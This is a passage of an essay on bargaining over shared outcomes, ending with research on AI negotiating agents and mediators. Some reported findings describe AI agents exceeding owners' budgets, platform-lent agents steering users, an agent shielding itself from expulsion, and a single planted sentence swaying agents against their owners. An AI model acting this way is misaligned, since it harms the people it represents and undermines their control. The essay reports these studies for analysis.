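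A better test is to raise the offer, since someone merely holding out for more money would welcome it. In 2005, Atran's team asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. Small sums covered a lost income or a demolished house, but a large one made the bomber seem to have acted for money.

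The test isn't conclusive. If Ash raises its offer from 25 units to 29, it reveals that it can give more, and Birch might feign outrage to get it. Survey respondents, like one mining group among a hundred, also risk almost nothing by exaggerating. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's choices may contradict what they say about infinite value. Tetlock (2003) adds in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* also disputes that people with such values always resist trade-offs.

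Most of the later support for the backfire effect comes from the same researchers. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that his team also worked with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, and found the effect for Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review, still warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire, though it accepts that people in such conflicts also calculate gains and losses.

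A 1993 Swiss survey offers more independent evidence. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and about 51% said yes. When they added a yearly payment to the proposal, support fell to about 25%. So money can weaken consent to a shared burden even when nobody's religion or homeland is at stake.

I think some refusals to compromise are probably sincere and others are tactics. This is a problem for the bargaining reply because the two look alike from outside, and treating a sincere refusal as a tactic makes it harder to overcome. If a deal needs a hundred signatures, a single sincere absolutist can block it without wanting anything in return.

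### Giving up something of the same kind

People who won't sell a sacred value may still exchange it for another. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) propose in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* that the human mind evolved to balance conflicting moral values, because our ancestors had obligations to many people at once and couldn't meet them all in full. If so, Ash might get further by giving up something it holds equally dear than by raising its payment. Ord suggests that moral trades could use a separate currency that buys only moral services, partly to spare people the discomfort of exchanging sacred things for ordinary money.

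A symbolic concession is rarely enough to complete a deal. When Atran and Axelrod put such proposals to leaders in 2007, Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas rejected a peace deal with American aid, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He thought an apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because people had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, wanted recognition of a Jewish state to come with new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept the country's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

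Whether an apology comes before an offer of money can matter a great deal. The new state of Israel badly needed money, but it refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed remorse for the murder of Europe's Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in September 1951, in a speech that also claimed, falsely, that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Even this half-hearted statement was enough to make reparations possible.

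Negotiators can also reinterpret a sacred value. In 1945 the United States had promised its people that it would accept only Japan's unconditional surrender, but the Japanese insisted on keeping their emperor. The Americans made clear that he could keep his title and liberty, but still called the surrender unconditional. Atran and Axelrod think something similar might be possible in Jerusalem, if Palestinians came to understand the holy city to mean its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount.

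These methods have drawbacks. A concession that means a lot to one side may violate something sacred to the other. Allowing headscarves in French state schools might please Muslims around the world, but many French people would see it as an attack on the equality of citizens. An apology that sounds insincere can also fail, as Donald Rumsfeld's did in 2004 after American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib. And if groups can win concessions by calling something sacred, their leaders have a reason to call more things sacred.

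### Objecting to how other people live

Ash can see the near side of the Moon, but people also have strong feelings about what others do out of sight. The economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that such feelings can bring personal freedom into conflict with mutual benefit. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more pleasure from knowing that Prude had to.

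| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

Suppose each person decides what he himself reads. Prude chooses between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he leaves it unread. Lewd chooses between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he reads it. So Lewd reads the book, but both of them would prefer Prude to read it. If society follows that shared preference, it overrides Prude's wish not to read. As Econlib explains, the three comparisons form a cycle, so every outcome loses to another.

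Sen proved that the problem is general. Suppose a rule for ranking outcomes works whatever people prefer, follows any preference that everyone shares, and gives at least two people the final say over one personal matter each. The rule will sometimes produce a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

A supporter of the bargaining reply would tell Prude and Lewd to sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to, leaving both better off. The philosopher John Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, sees no conflict between this contract and liberalism, since free people may make foolish agreements. The theorem still holds, but on this view the right to decide what to read includes the right to trade that decision away.

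A commenter called dsquared replied that the difficulty lies in enforcing the contract. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state has to punish him for reading. Holbo accepted that a liberal state can refuse to enforce some contracts, such as contracts to sell oneself into slavery. The contract between Prude and Lewd needs an enforcer, because Prude would rather leave the book in a drawer and say he had read it, and the enforcer would have to watch what both men read at home.

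A contract therefore captures the surplus, but only by treating disapproval as an injury. Bargaining theory treats a neighbour who can't sleep because of your religion the same as one who can't sleep because of your machines, since both will pay you to stop.

A sale can hurt people who never agreed to it. Suppose a congregation of 50 needs at least 40 members to survive, and membership is worth $1,000 a year to each. Hostile neighbours could pay eleven members slightly more than $1,000 a year each to leave. The congregation would then close, and the other 39 members would together lose $39,000 a year without compensation, even though their property remained secure. Sen suggested that liberty may depend in the end on people learning to respect each other's personal choices, which no trading rule can guarantee.

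### Living apart

Groups that can't agree on a rule may not need a common one. Prudes could live in one region and Lewds in another, each under its own laws. Space would have plenty of room for this, as in the trade that gave environmentalists the Earth and utilitarians the distant galaxies.

Separation works best when people care mainly about what happens near them. It doesn't help a Prude who objects to Lewd reading the book anywhere. Someone who thinks torturing digital minds is monstrous will still object if it happens in another galaxy. People born in a region may also hate its rules, so separation protects them only if they can afford to leave and another region admits them.

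Separation fails completely when everyone must share the same outcome. Ash and Birch can't each have their own near side of the Moon, and two regions can't have different global climates. A ban on a weapon that could kill everyone does little good if one region allows it. The bargaining reply was needed for these shared outcomes, so separation mostly solves problems that secure shares had already made easier.

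### When one side's success is the other's failure

Ash and Birch always wanted opposite things on the Moon, but they could make a deal because both also wanted something else, which Ash could offer in exchange. Suppose instead that they care only about the near side. Ash wants as little of it mined as possible, Birch wants as much as possible, and each rates its best outcome at 10 and its worst at 0.

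| Outcome | Worth to Ash | Worth to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No mining | 10 | 0 |
| Half the surface mined | 5 | 5 |
| A coin toss between all and nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The whole surface mined | 0 | 10 |

The numbers in every row add up to 10, so anything that gives Ash 3 more leaves Birch with 3 less, and there is no surplus to share. A side payment wouldn't create one, because Birch would spend the money on excavators and Ash would lose exactly as much as Birch gained. If Birch is free to mine, it will refuse every offer, however skilled the negotiators are.

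A lottery can still help if the groups would otherwise fight, as two countries might over a territory. Suppose a fight would give Ash a 54% chance of getting its way and Birch a 36% chance, with a 10% chance of wrecking the Moon so badly that both rate the result at 0. Fighting is worth 5.4 to Ash and 3.6 to Birch. A lottery that gives Ash a 60% chance and Birch a 40% chance is better for both, worth 6 to Ash and 4 to Birch. But the lottery only removes the risk of wrecking the Moon, and one group still gets nothing it wanted.

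Whether they should divide the Moon instead depends on how they value part of it. If a single mine would ruin the whole view for Ash, mining half the surface would be worth 0 to Ash and 5 to Birch, and a coin toss would be fairer. If having half were worth 8 to each, they should divide it, and their aims would not be completely opposed. Ord notes that when a choice comes up repeatedly, people can also take turns. That suits a rule they can reverse every year, but mining can't be undone. People who hold the Moon sacred might also find gambling with it as offensive as selling it.

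Complete opposition is probably rare among people. Rebecca and Christopher disagreed about guns but both liked Oxfam, and Ord points out that trade needs only one such area of agreement. Complete opposition could become more common if groups came to care about little except how the universe's resources are used, since they would then have few other things to trade.

### Those with nothing to offer

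Everyone in these examples owns something, but chickens own nothing, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Forethought observes that many groups who suffered cruelty or discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who haven't been born. Developers might even design digital minds that enjoy their work and never complain, although keeping such minds in servitude might still be wrong.

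Beings without resources, such as farm animals, count in a bargain only to the extent that somebody with resources cares about them. Suppose it would cost Birch 20 units to treat its farm animals decently, and Ash's members would pay 6 for this. The two groups will make no deal, however much the animals suffer, because the animals' own interests add nothing to the 6. If Ash were much richer and would pay 24, the animals would be spared, even though neither the suffering at stake nor Ash's concern about it had changed.

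Ash and Birch could also make a deal that harms the animals, such as moving a mine from the Moon to a forest on Earth.

Sympathisers can buy better treatment for animals and future generations where it is cheap, but giving them their own shares of resources, with trustees to bargain for them, would be a more thorough remedy. For example, a trust for future generations might own a tenth of the world's resources. Bargaining is unlikely to create such a trust, because the present owners would have to give up part of their shares to beings that can offer nothing in return. The trustees would also have to guess what a chicken or an unborn person would accept.

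AI systems raise further difficulties if they turn out to have interests that matter morally. An intent-aligned system wouldn't bargain against its owner on its own behalf. And if every such system got a share, an owner who controlled them could make a million copies and claim a million shares.

### Should people be free to sell anything?

Some people object to certain sales even when buyer and seller both want them. According to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, about 90% of the people in one of Tetlock's surveys opposed markets in human organs and in adoption.

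In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz objects to markets in which sellers are desperate or don't understand what they are selling, and to markets that severely harm the people involved or their standing as equals. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel shares the worry about desperate sellers but adds that a price can corrupt the thing sold. He discusses the Swiss survey, in which the payment seems to have made a civic duty feel like a bribe.

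One objection to a ban is that it removes an option without removing the poverty that made it attractive. Someone who would have sold a kidney to pay a debt would still have the debt. If desperation is the problem, it would be better to give people enough to live on. The bargaining reply partly addresses this, since it assumes that everyone's share is secure, but a secure share can still be very small.

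This doesn't fully answer Satz, because a market can also affect people who don't want to use it. She points out that where kidneys are for sale, moneylenders may treat them as collateral, so a poor person who refuses to sell finds it harder to borrow.

A different difficulty for Sandel's objection is that people disagree about what money corrupts. Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about ordinary purchases, such as food and legal services, and about sales of organs, votes and the right to a jury trial, among other things. Sales like those of organs and votes outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists, but libertarians barely minded them. Socialists were more offended than the others even by the ordinary purchases. A worldwide ban on a kind of sale would impose one community's view on the rest, so it may be better to let each group forbid it among its own members.

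Bargaining can't settle whether to allow sales that would undermine bargaining itself. People who sell themselves into slavery can't make any later bargains, and a rich group that can buy enough votes can take over the institutions that keep everyone else's share secure. Defenders of bargaining therefore have their own reason to forbid these sales. They need the ban in place before trading starts, or the rich group could buy its way out of it.

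## Can AI representatives and mediators make the deals that people cannot?

Some deals fail because they cost too much to arrange. Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of damage a year to each of 10,000 residents, and filters that would stop it cost $200,000 a year. The residents could pay for the filters and still be $300,000 a year better off. But suppose each resident has to spend two hours a year finding the others, agreeing on terms and handing over the money. If they value an hour at $20, arranging the deal costs $400,000 a year, which is more than they would gain, so the smoke continues. If software could do the same work for $1 per resident each year, arranging the deal would cost $10,000 and leave the residents $290,000 a year better off.

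An *AI representative* is an AI system that negotiates for one person or group. An *AI mediator* serves all the parties to a dispute and proposes terms to them.

### A negotiator for everyone

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes an AI representative for every person. Krier, who wrote it in a personal capacity, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind. Each representative would learn its owner's wishes through many conversations and then negotiate with other people's representatives around the clock. It might learn, for example, that its owner will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

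One of Krier's examples is a street where a child has asthma. The family's representative sets a fee for diesel trucks to drive past. A delivery company's representative compares the fee with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the other representatives waive the fee, or even pay to clear the road. A ban on diesel would treat the delivery and the hospital trip alike, and a government couldn't tell them apart without facts that only the residents have.

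Easier negotiation could also help people who have little bargaining power because they are scattered. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose AI representatives form a coalition almost instantly and quote a factory a single price for its extra emissions. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

Krier would let willingness to pay settle matters such as delivery routes, but give each person an equal vote on community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. A rich minority and a poor majority may disagree about which method to use, because the rich do better when money decides and the poor do better in a vote. Using either method to settle that disagreement would favour one side.

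To stop good representation from becoming a luxury, Krier suggests that governments give everyone computing credits, much as they provide public defenders. Existing law and democratic politics would decide who starts with which rights, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet.

A representative's designers would also have to decide whether it should copy its owner's quirks. People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose Ash would pay only 15 units to keep the Moon unmined but would demand 25 to give up a veto over mining if it already had one. If Birch offered 18 units for the veto, a representative that copied Ash would refuse. One that treated the gap between the two amounts as a bias might accept, and Birch would then mine the Moon.

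### What stays with the state

Krier wants the state to be a "framework guarantor" that defines property, enforces contracts and punishes crime. The law would also limit what a representative could do for its owner. Within those limits, the company that supplied it could add its own rules, and the owner would decide the rest. This representative wouldn't be purely intent-aligned, because it would refuse to help its owner commit fraud.

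Bargaining cannot address some risks. Krier points out that someone who plans to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal. If a discovery gave any single person a cheap way to threaten civilisation, the state would have to forbid its use, since no payment could compensate everyone else.

This exception covers some of the most important collective outcomes, such as a worldwide ban on a weapon. Krier would leave such bans to the state, but no state governs the whole world, so governments would still have to bargain with one another. Krier hopes the same tools might one day help with disputes between states, but Krier's examples mostly involve neighbours, companies and local government.

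### When everyone's negotiating gets cheaper

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) develop a more cautious version of the idea, which covers only markets and sets superintelligence aside. They agree that AI could take over much of the work of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. An AI system doesn't get tired or have to give up other work to negotiate, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early. It could begin negotiating in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

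They expect some of the largest gains to come from methods that people have found too laborious. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers. Each worker applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. When the applications stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current match. But workers may first have to rank thousands of employers. An AI system that knew their tastes could do this for them.

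Groups bargaining over collective outcomes could benefit in a similar way. Ash and Birch might never notice that one could agree to close its farms if the other left the Moon unmined, but their representatives could compare thousands of such deals.

An AI representative can only make such deals if it knows what its owner wants. Shahidi and colleagues contrast someone selling a house, who mainly cares about price and speed, with someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. Small errors in describing complicated preferences can add up to a bad choice. Preferences about shared outcomes are probably even harder to describe, because most people have never had to decide, for example, how much keeping the Moon unmined is worth to them.

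Making negotiation easy for everyone also causes problems. If applicants can use AI to write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive far too many, and a careful letter no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job. A reader of Krier's essay similarly argued that some effort or expense is useful because it reveals what people want. Ash faces a similar problem on the Moon, where thousands of groups may ask for payment if claiming a planned mine takes no effort or money.

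Some of those groups may not exist. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person could run many agents under different identities and so collect several payments or cast several votes. Reliable proof of identity would help, but it would require wide adoption and might make it harder to negotiate anonymously.

AI representatives may also serve someone other than their users. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them for a transaction. A borrowed agent may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Good representation could also become more expensive as the stakes rise, if agents negotiate better with more computing power.

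### Would people with good advisers lose control?

Unequal representation is central to a dispute about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of influence that Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned of. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) that giving every person a capable, aligned AI representative early enough would resolve most of the problem.

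Such a representative would invest its owner's wealth as well as anyone else's AI could, which is strategy-stealing on a personal scale. It would also warn its owner when shareholders were about to lose control of a company or voters were about to lose control of a democracy, so that people could act while they still had the power.

This argument doesn't depend on people being public-spirited, because directors, shareholders and ministers generally want to keep their own positions. If a company's board considers handing all its decisions to an AI system, an honest adviser can tell each director that they may never get control back. Humans would lose power completely only if leaders of many organisations ignored such warnings. Greenblatt still thinks a small group of people could plausibly end up with most of the power.

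To make good representatives available, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let others customise their models in depth, with safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Many firms could then compete to offer the representative most faithful to its user, without each having to build a leading model.

Kulveit replied in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that states and companies will have AI representatives too, and can pay for more computing power than individuals can. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, so a clever opponent has a chance. A cheap AI model may have much less chance against the best model running with a huge budget.

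Kulveit also thinks that organisations have more to gain from AI than individuals do. A company's thinking is currently spread across many people, who misunderstand one another and lose information. AI could prevent much of this, whereas a single person's brain already works well as one agent.

Even if everyone's AI were equally capable, a company's systems would share information and pursue the same aims, while citizens' representatives would serve millions of people who want different things. Kulveit therefore thinks that personal representatives would help "on the margin", but that people need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

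The filter example shows why this objection is serious. Each resident's share of the cost is $20, and each gains $50 from clean air whether or not they pay. A representative that faithfully served one resident would therefore let the others pay. If all 10,000 representatives did this, the smoke would continue even if negotiating cost almost nothing, because each resident would still have a reason to free-ride. The factory's owner doesn't face this problem because they have a single budget.

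One reader replied to Kulveit that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. They might, for example, quickly arrange conditional pledges, though holdouts and free riders could still hinder them.

Another reader proposed a government-run parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative. This would deal with unequal computing power, but the government would control the system. A reader of Greenblatt's post had already warned that a government could require all representatives to put the law before their owners, and then rewrite the law to suit itself. Krier's representatives would also put the law first, so they would protect people from a hostile government only if something else stopped that government from changing the law.

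The same reader asked what a representative could do for a worker who had lost their job to machines and had nothing to offer. The bargaining reply assumes that the worker would still own a secure share of resources, which the representative could trade. Without that share, even an excellent negotiator may have very little to offer.

Greenblatt makes a good case that some people would keep control, but Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt that most people would have much say in shared decisions. How much an advantage in computing power matters is partly an empirical question. Kulveit wrote that nobody had a good theory of it, and that his research group had to cut its bargaining experiments almost to nothing for lack of funding.

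### What happens when AI systems haggle?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let versions of its AI model Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods.

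Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the company's most capable models. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus on average sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought one for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

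People didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If this happened in more important negotiations, a group with a weak representative might not realise it needed a better one. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues.

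Earlier experiments found more serious failures. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Stronger models generally got better terms. Some buyers' agents exceeded their owners' budgets, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Agents with large budgets also settled too readily, even though they were told to get the lowest price. Ash might therefore pay more simply because it told its representative that it could spend up to 30 units.

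*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was likely to be. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. They captured 95.4% of the largest possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay.

However, the agents took almost three rounds on average, whereas ideal players would have needed 1.25. Each round reduced the value of the deal, so the delay wiped out between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu chose the size of these reductions to test the agents under pressure, so the loss could be far smaller if AI systems exchange offers in seconds and nothing urgent depends on the result.

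More capable models created more value and accepted fewer contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Capability was less useful for predicting how the two sides split the gains. When the same model played both sides, the buyer received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

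Such tendencies could outweigh a model's general ability. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48%. On the Moon, Birch is in effect selling its restraint. If those shares carried over, it would receive 22.7 units with the Qwen model and 24.8 with Google's, even though both groups' resources and fallbacks would be the same in each case.

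How patient the agents were told to be had the largest effect on how they divided the gain, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. In theory, the more patient side gets better terms, and an owner in a hurry can tell an agent to act as if it has plenty of time. But in the experiment, each agent knew the other's stated patience. In a real negotiation, each side could claim to be extremely patient, and the other would have little reason to believe it without proof.

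Instructions can also affect the results of bargaining. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations. The strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the results. An earlier report by Vaccaro's team, which Shah and colleagues cite in a study of house sales, found that agents that seemed warm reached agreement more often. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. Perhaps a casual request to be tough has much less effect than a carefully designed strategy.

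*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how humans and four small OpenAI models negotiated house sales. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The median human deal was $230,000, exactly halfway. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

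Shah and colleagues then gave one side or both a better alternative or more time. This should have changed the price, but it mostly didn't. When the agents had details about the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 both when the seller was in the stronger position and when the buyer was. A representative like this would fail to use a good fallback to get a better deal, though it might also fail to exploit a weak opponent.

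These small models are now well behind the best. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer and older agents against a simulated opponent whose hidden limits and behaviour the researchers controlled. The leading models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained, how well they judged the opponent and how well they followed the rules.

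### What haggling leaves out

A seller in these experiments needs only one buyer's consent. If a deal fails, both keep what they had, and others in the market can still trade. A group that wants the Moon left unmined may need the consent of everyone who could mine it. Even the 98.9% success rate that Liang and Xu found could be too low for a deal that needs 100 signatures.

Price experiments also leave out free riding, because a bike belongs only to the person who buys it. In Project Deal, people exchanged the goods at the end, so nobody had to trust a promise for fifty years. Nobody threatened to destroy a rival's bike or thought selling it was morally wrong. The experiments show that AI can remove much of the work of making ordinary deals, but we learn little from them about whether AI would make the other obstacles to collective outcomes easier or harder to overcome.

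### What can a mediator add?

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for groups rather than pairs of traders, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a divisive political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predictions as if they were votes. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their comments to write a new one.

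More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together during the process. The successful statements followed the majority view but also accommodated dissenting views.

This was an important early result, but 56% is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also gave up nothing by supporting a statement. Ash and Birch might both endorse a paragraph about the Moon's value to humanity and still disagree about who should pay for the lost mine.

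Krier would go further and have AI representatives deliberate for citizens continuously, citing research that infers a person's general principles from a few of their choices. This would let far more people take part, but people who never read the arguments can't be persuaded by them. Some of the agreement in the Habermas Machine experiments came from participants changing their minds in response to arguments they had read.

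A mediator could help more directly with bargains by keeping secrets. Suppose Ash hardly minds closing its farms. Ash wouldn't want to tell Birch this, because Birch might then demand something more. But Ash could tell a mediator, which could propose exchanging the farms for the mine without revealing how little Ash cares about them.

But the parties may also lie to the mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would still apply to even a superintelligent mediator if it had to rely on what the parties reported, because the limit the theorem describes comes from their reasons to lie.

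AI could help if it made the parties' claims verifiable. In the earlier example, 100 mining groups would each lose either 1 unit or 3, and their exaggerated claims came to more than the 250 units Ash would pay. If each group's representative had years of reliable records, and a mediator could inspect them and report only the size of the loss, the groups that would lose 3 would gladly open their records, so a group that refused would in effect admit that it would lose only 1.

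If half the groups had the larger loss, Ash could pay each of them 3.2 units and each of the others 1.2, for a total of 220. Ash would gain 30 and every group would gain 0.2. This may be the best argument that AI could make deals that people can't. Such a deal would still require records that nobody can fake, and a group that expected an inspection could mislead its own representative for years beforehand. Shahidi and colleagues already expect consumers' agents to hold back information to get better prices. A group whose loss everyone knew could still hold out for more than its loss.

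The mediator might favour one side. In Liang and Xu's experiments, a model that played both buyer and seller didn't necessarily divide the gains evenly, and how it divided them depended on the company that made it. The parties would need to test for bias before they agreed on whose model to use, especially since the participants in Project Deal didn't notice when their agents got worse terms.

### Groups that make their own rules

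Some experiments study collective outcomes more directly by giving several AI agents a resource to share. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, each agent could take as much as it liked from a renewable resource, but the resource would collapse if the agents took too much in total. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed to preserve it.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents make binding laws for a similar game. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. Whatever they leave doubles by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. If the capacity is 100, they can safely take 50 units a round, well above the 35 they need. The agents write their laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal, and a law takes effect automatically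 if a majority votes for it.

All the agents avoided starvation for the full 12 rounds in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 with them. This is encouraging, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

Laws helped much less when the lake's capacity gradually fell to 56. The agents could then take only 28 units a round without reducing the stock, and 28 units was enough for exactly four of them. Rehm also tried giving the agents more time to reason, letting one agent pass laws alone, and starting the group with a treasury of 100 units.

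| Arrangement when the lake can feed only four | Runs in which nobody starved |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 of 40 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 of 40 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 of 40 |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 6 of 40 |
| Majority vote, with a treasury of 100 units | 11 of 40 |

With extended reasoning, every successful group expelled at least one member. With a treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the reserve. Side payments can therefore turn a choice about whom to sacrifice into a question of how to divide money. But the lake fell at most 7 units short each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for the whole game, and the agents still failed to save everyone in most runs.

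Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. In the ordinary runs with majority voting, 1.6% of proposals passed when the test named the agent who would have to leave. Rehm then held repeated votes on a single law, changing how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an immediate victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing the agents the full program did not eliminate the difference.

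None of these agents represented a person or group with its own share of resources. A faithful representative might fight much harder against a law that hurt its owner. Some of the agents did protect themselves. One Qwen model supported its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, but only 3% of the time when they would expel itself.

This self-protection was easy to weaken. In Rehm's tests, changing one sentence of the instructions could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. If representatives were as easy to sway, a rival who slipped such a sentence into the negotiations could get them to vote against their owners' interests.
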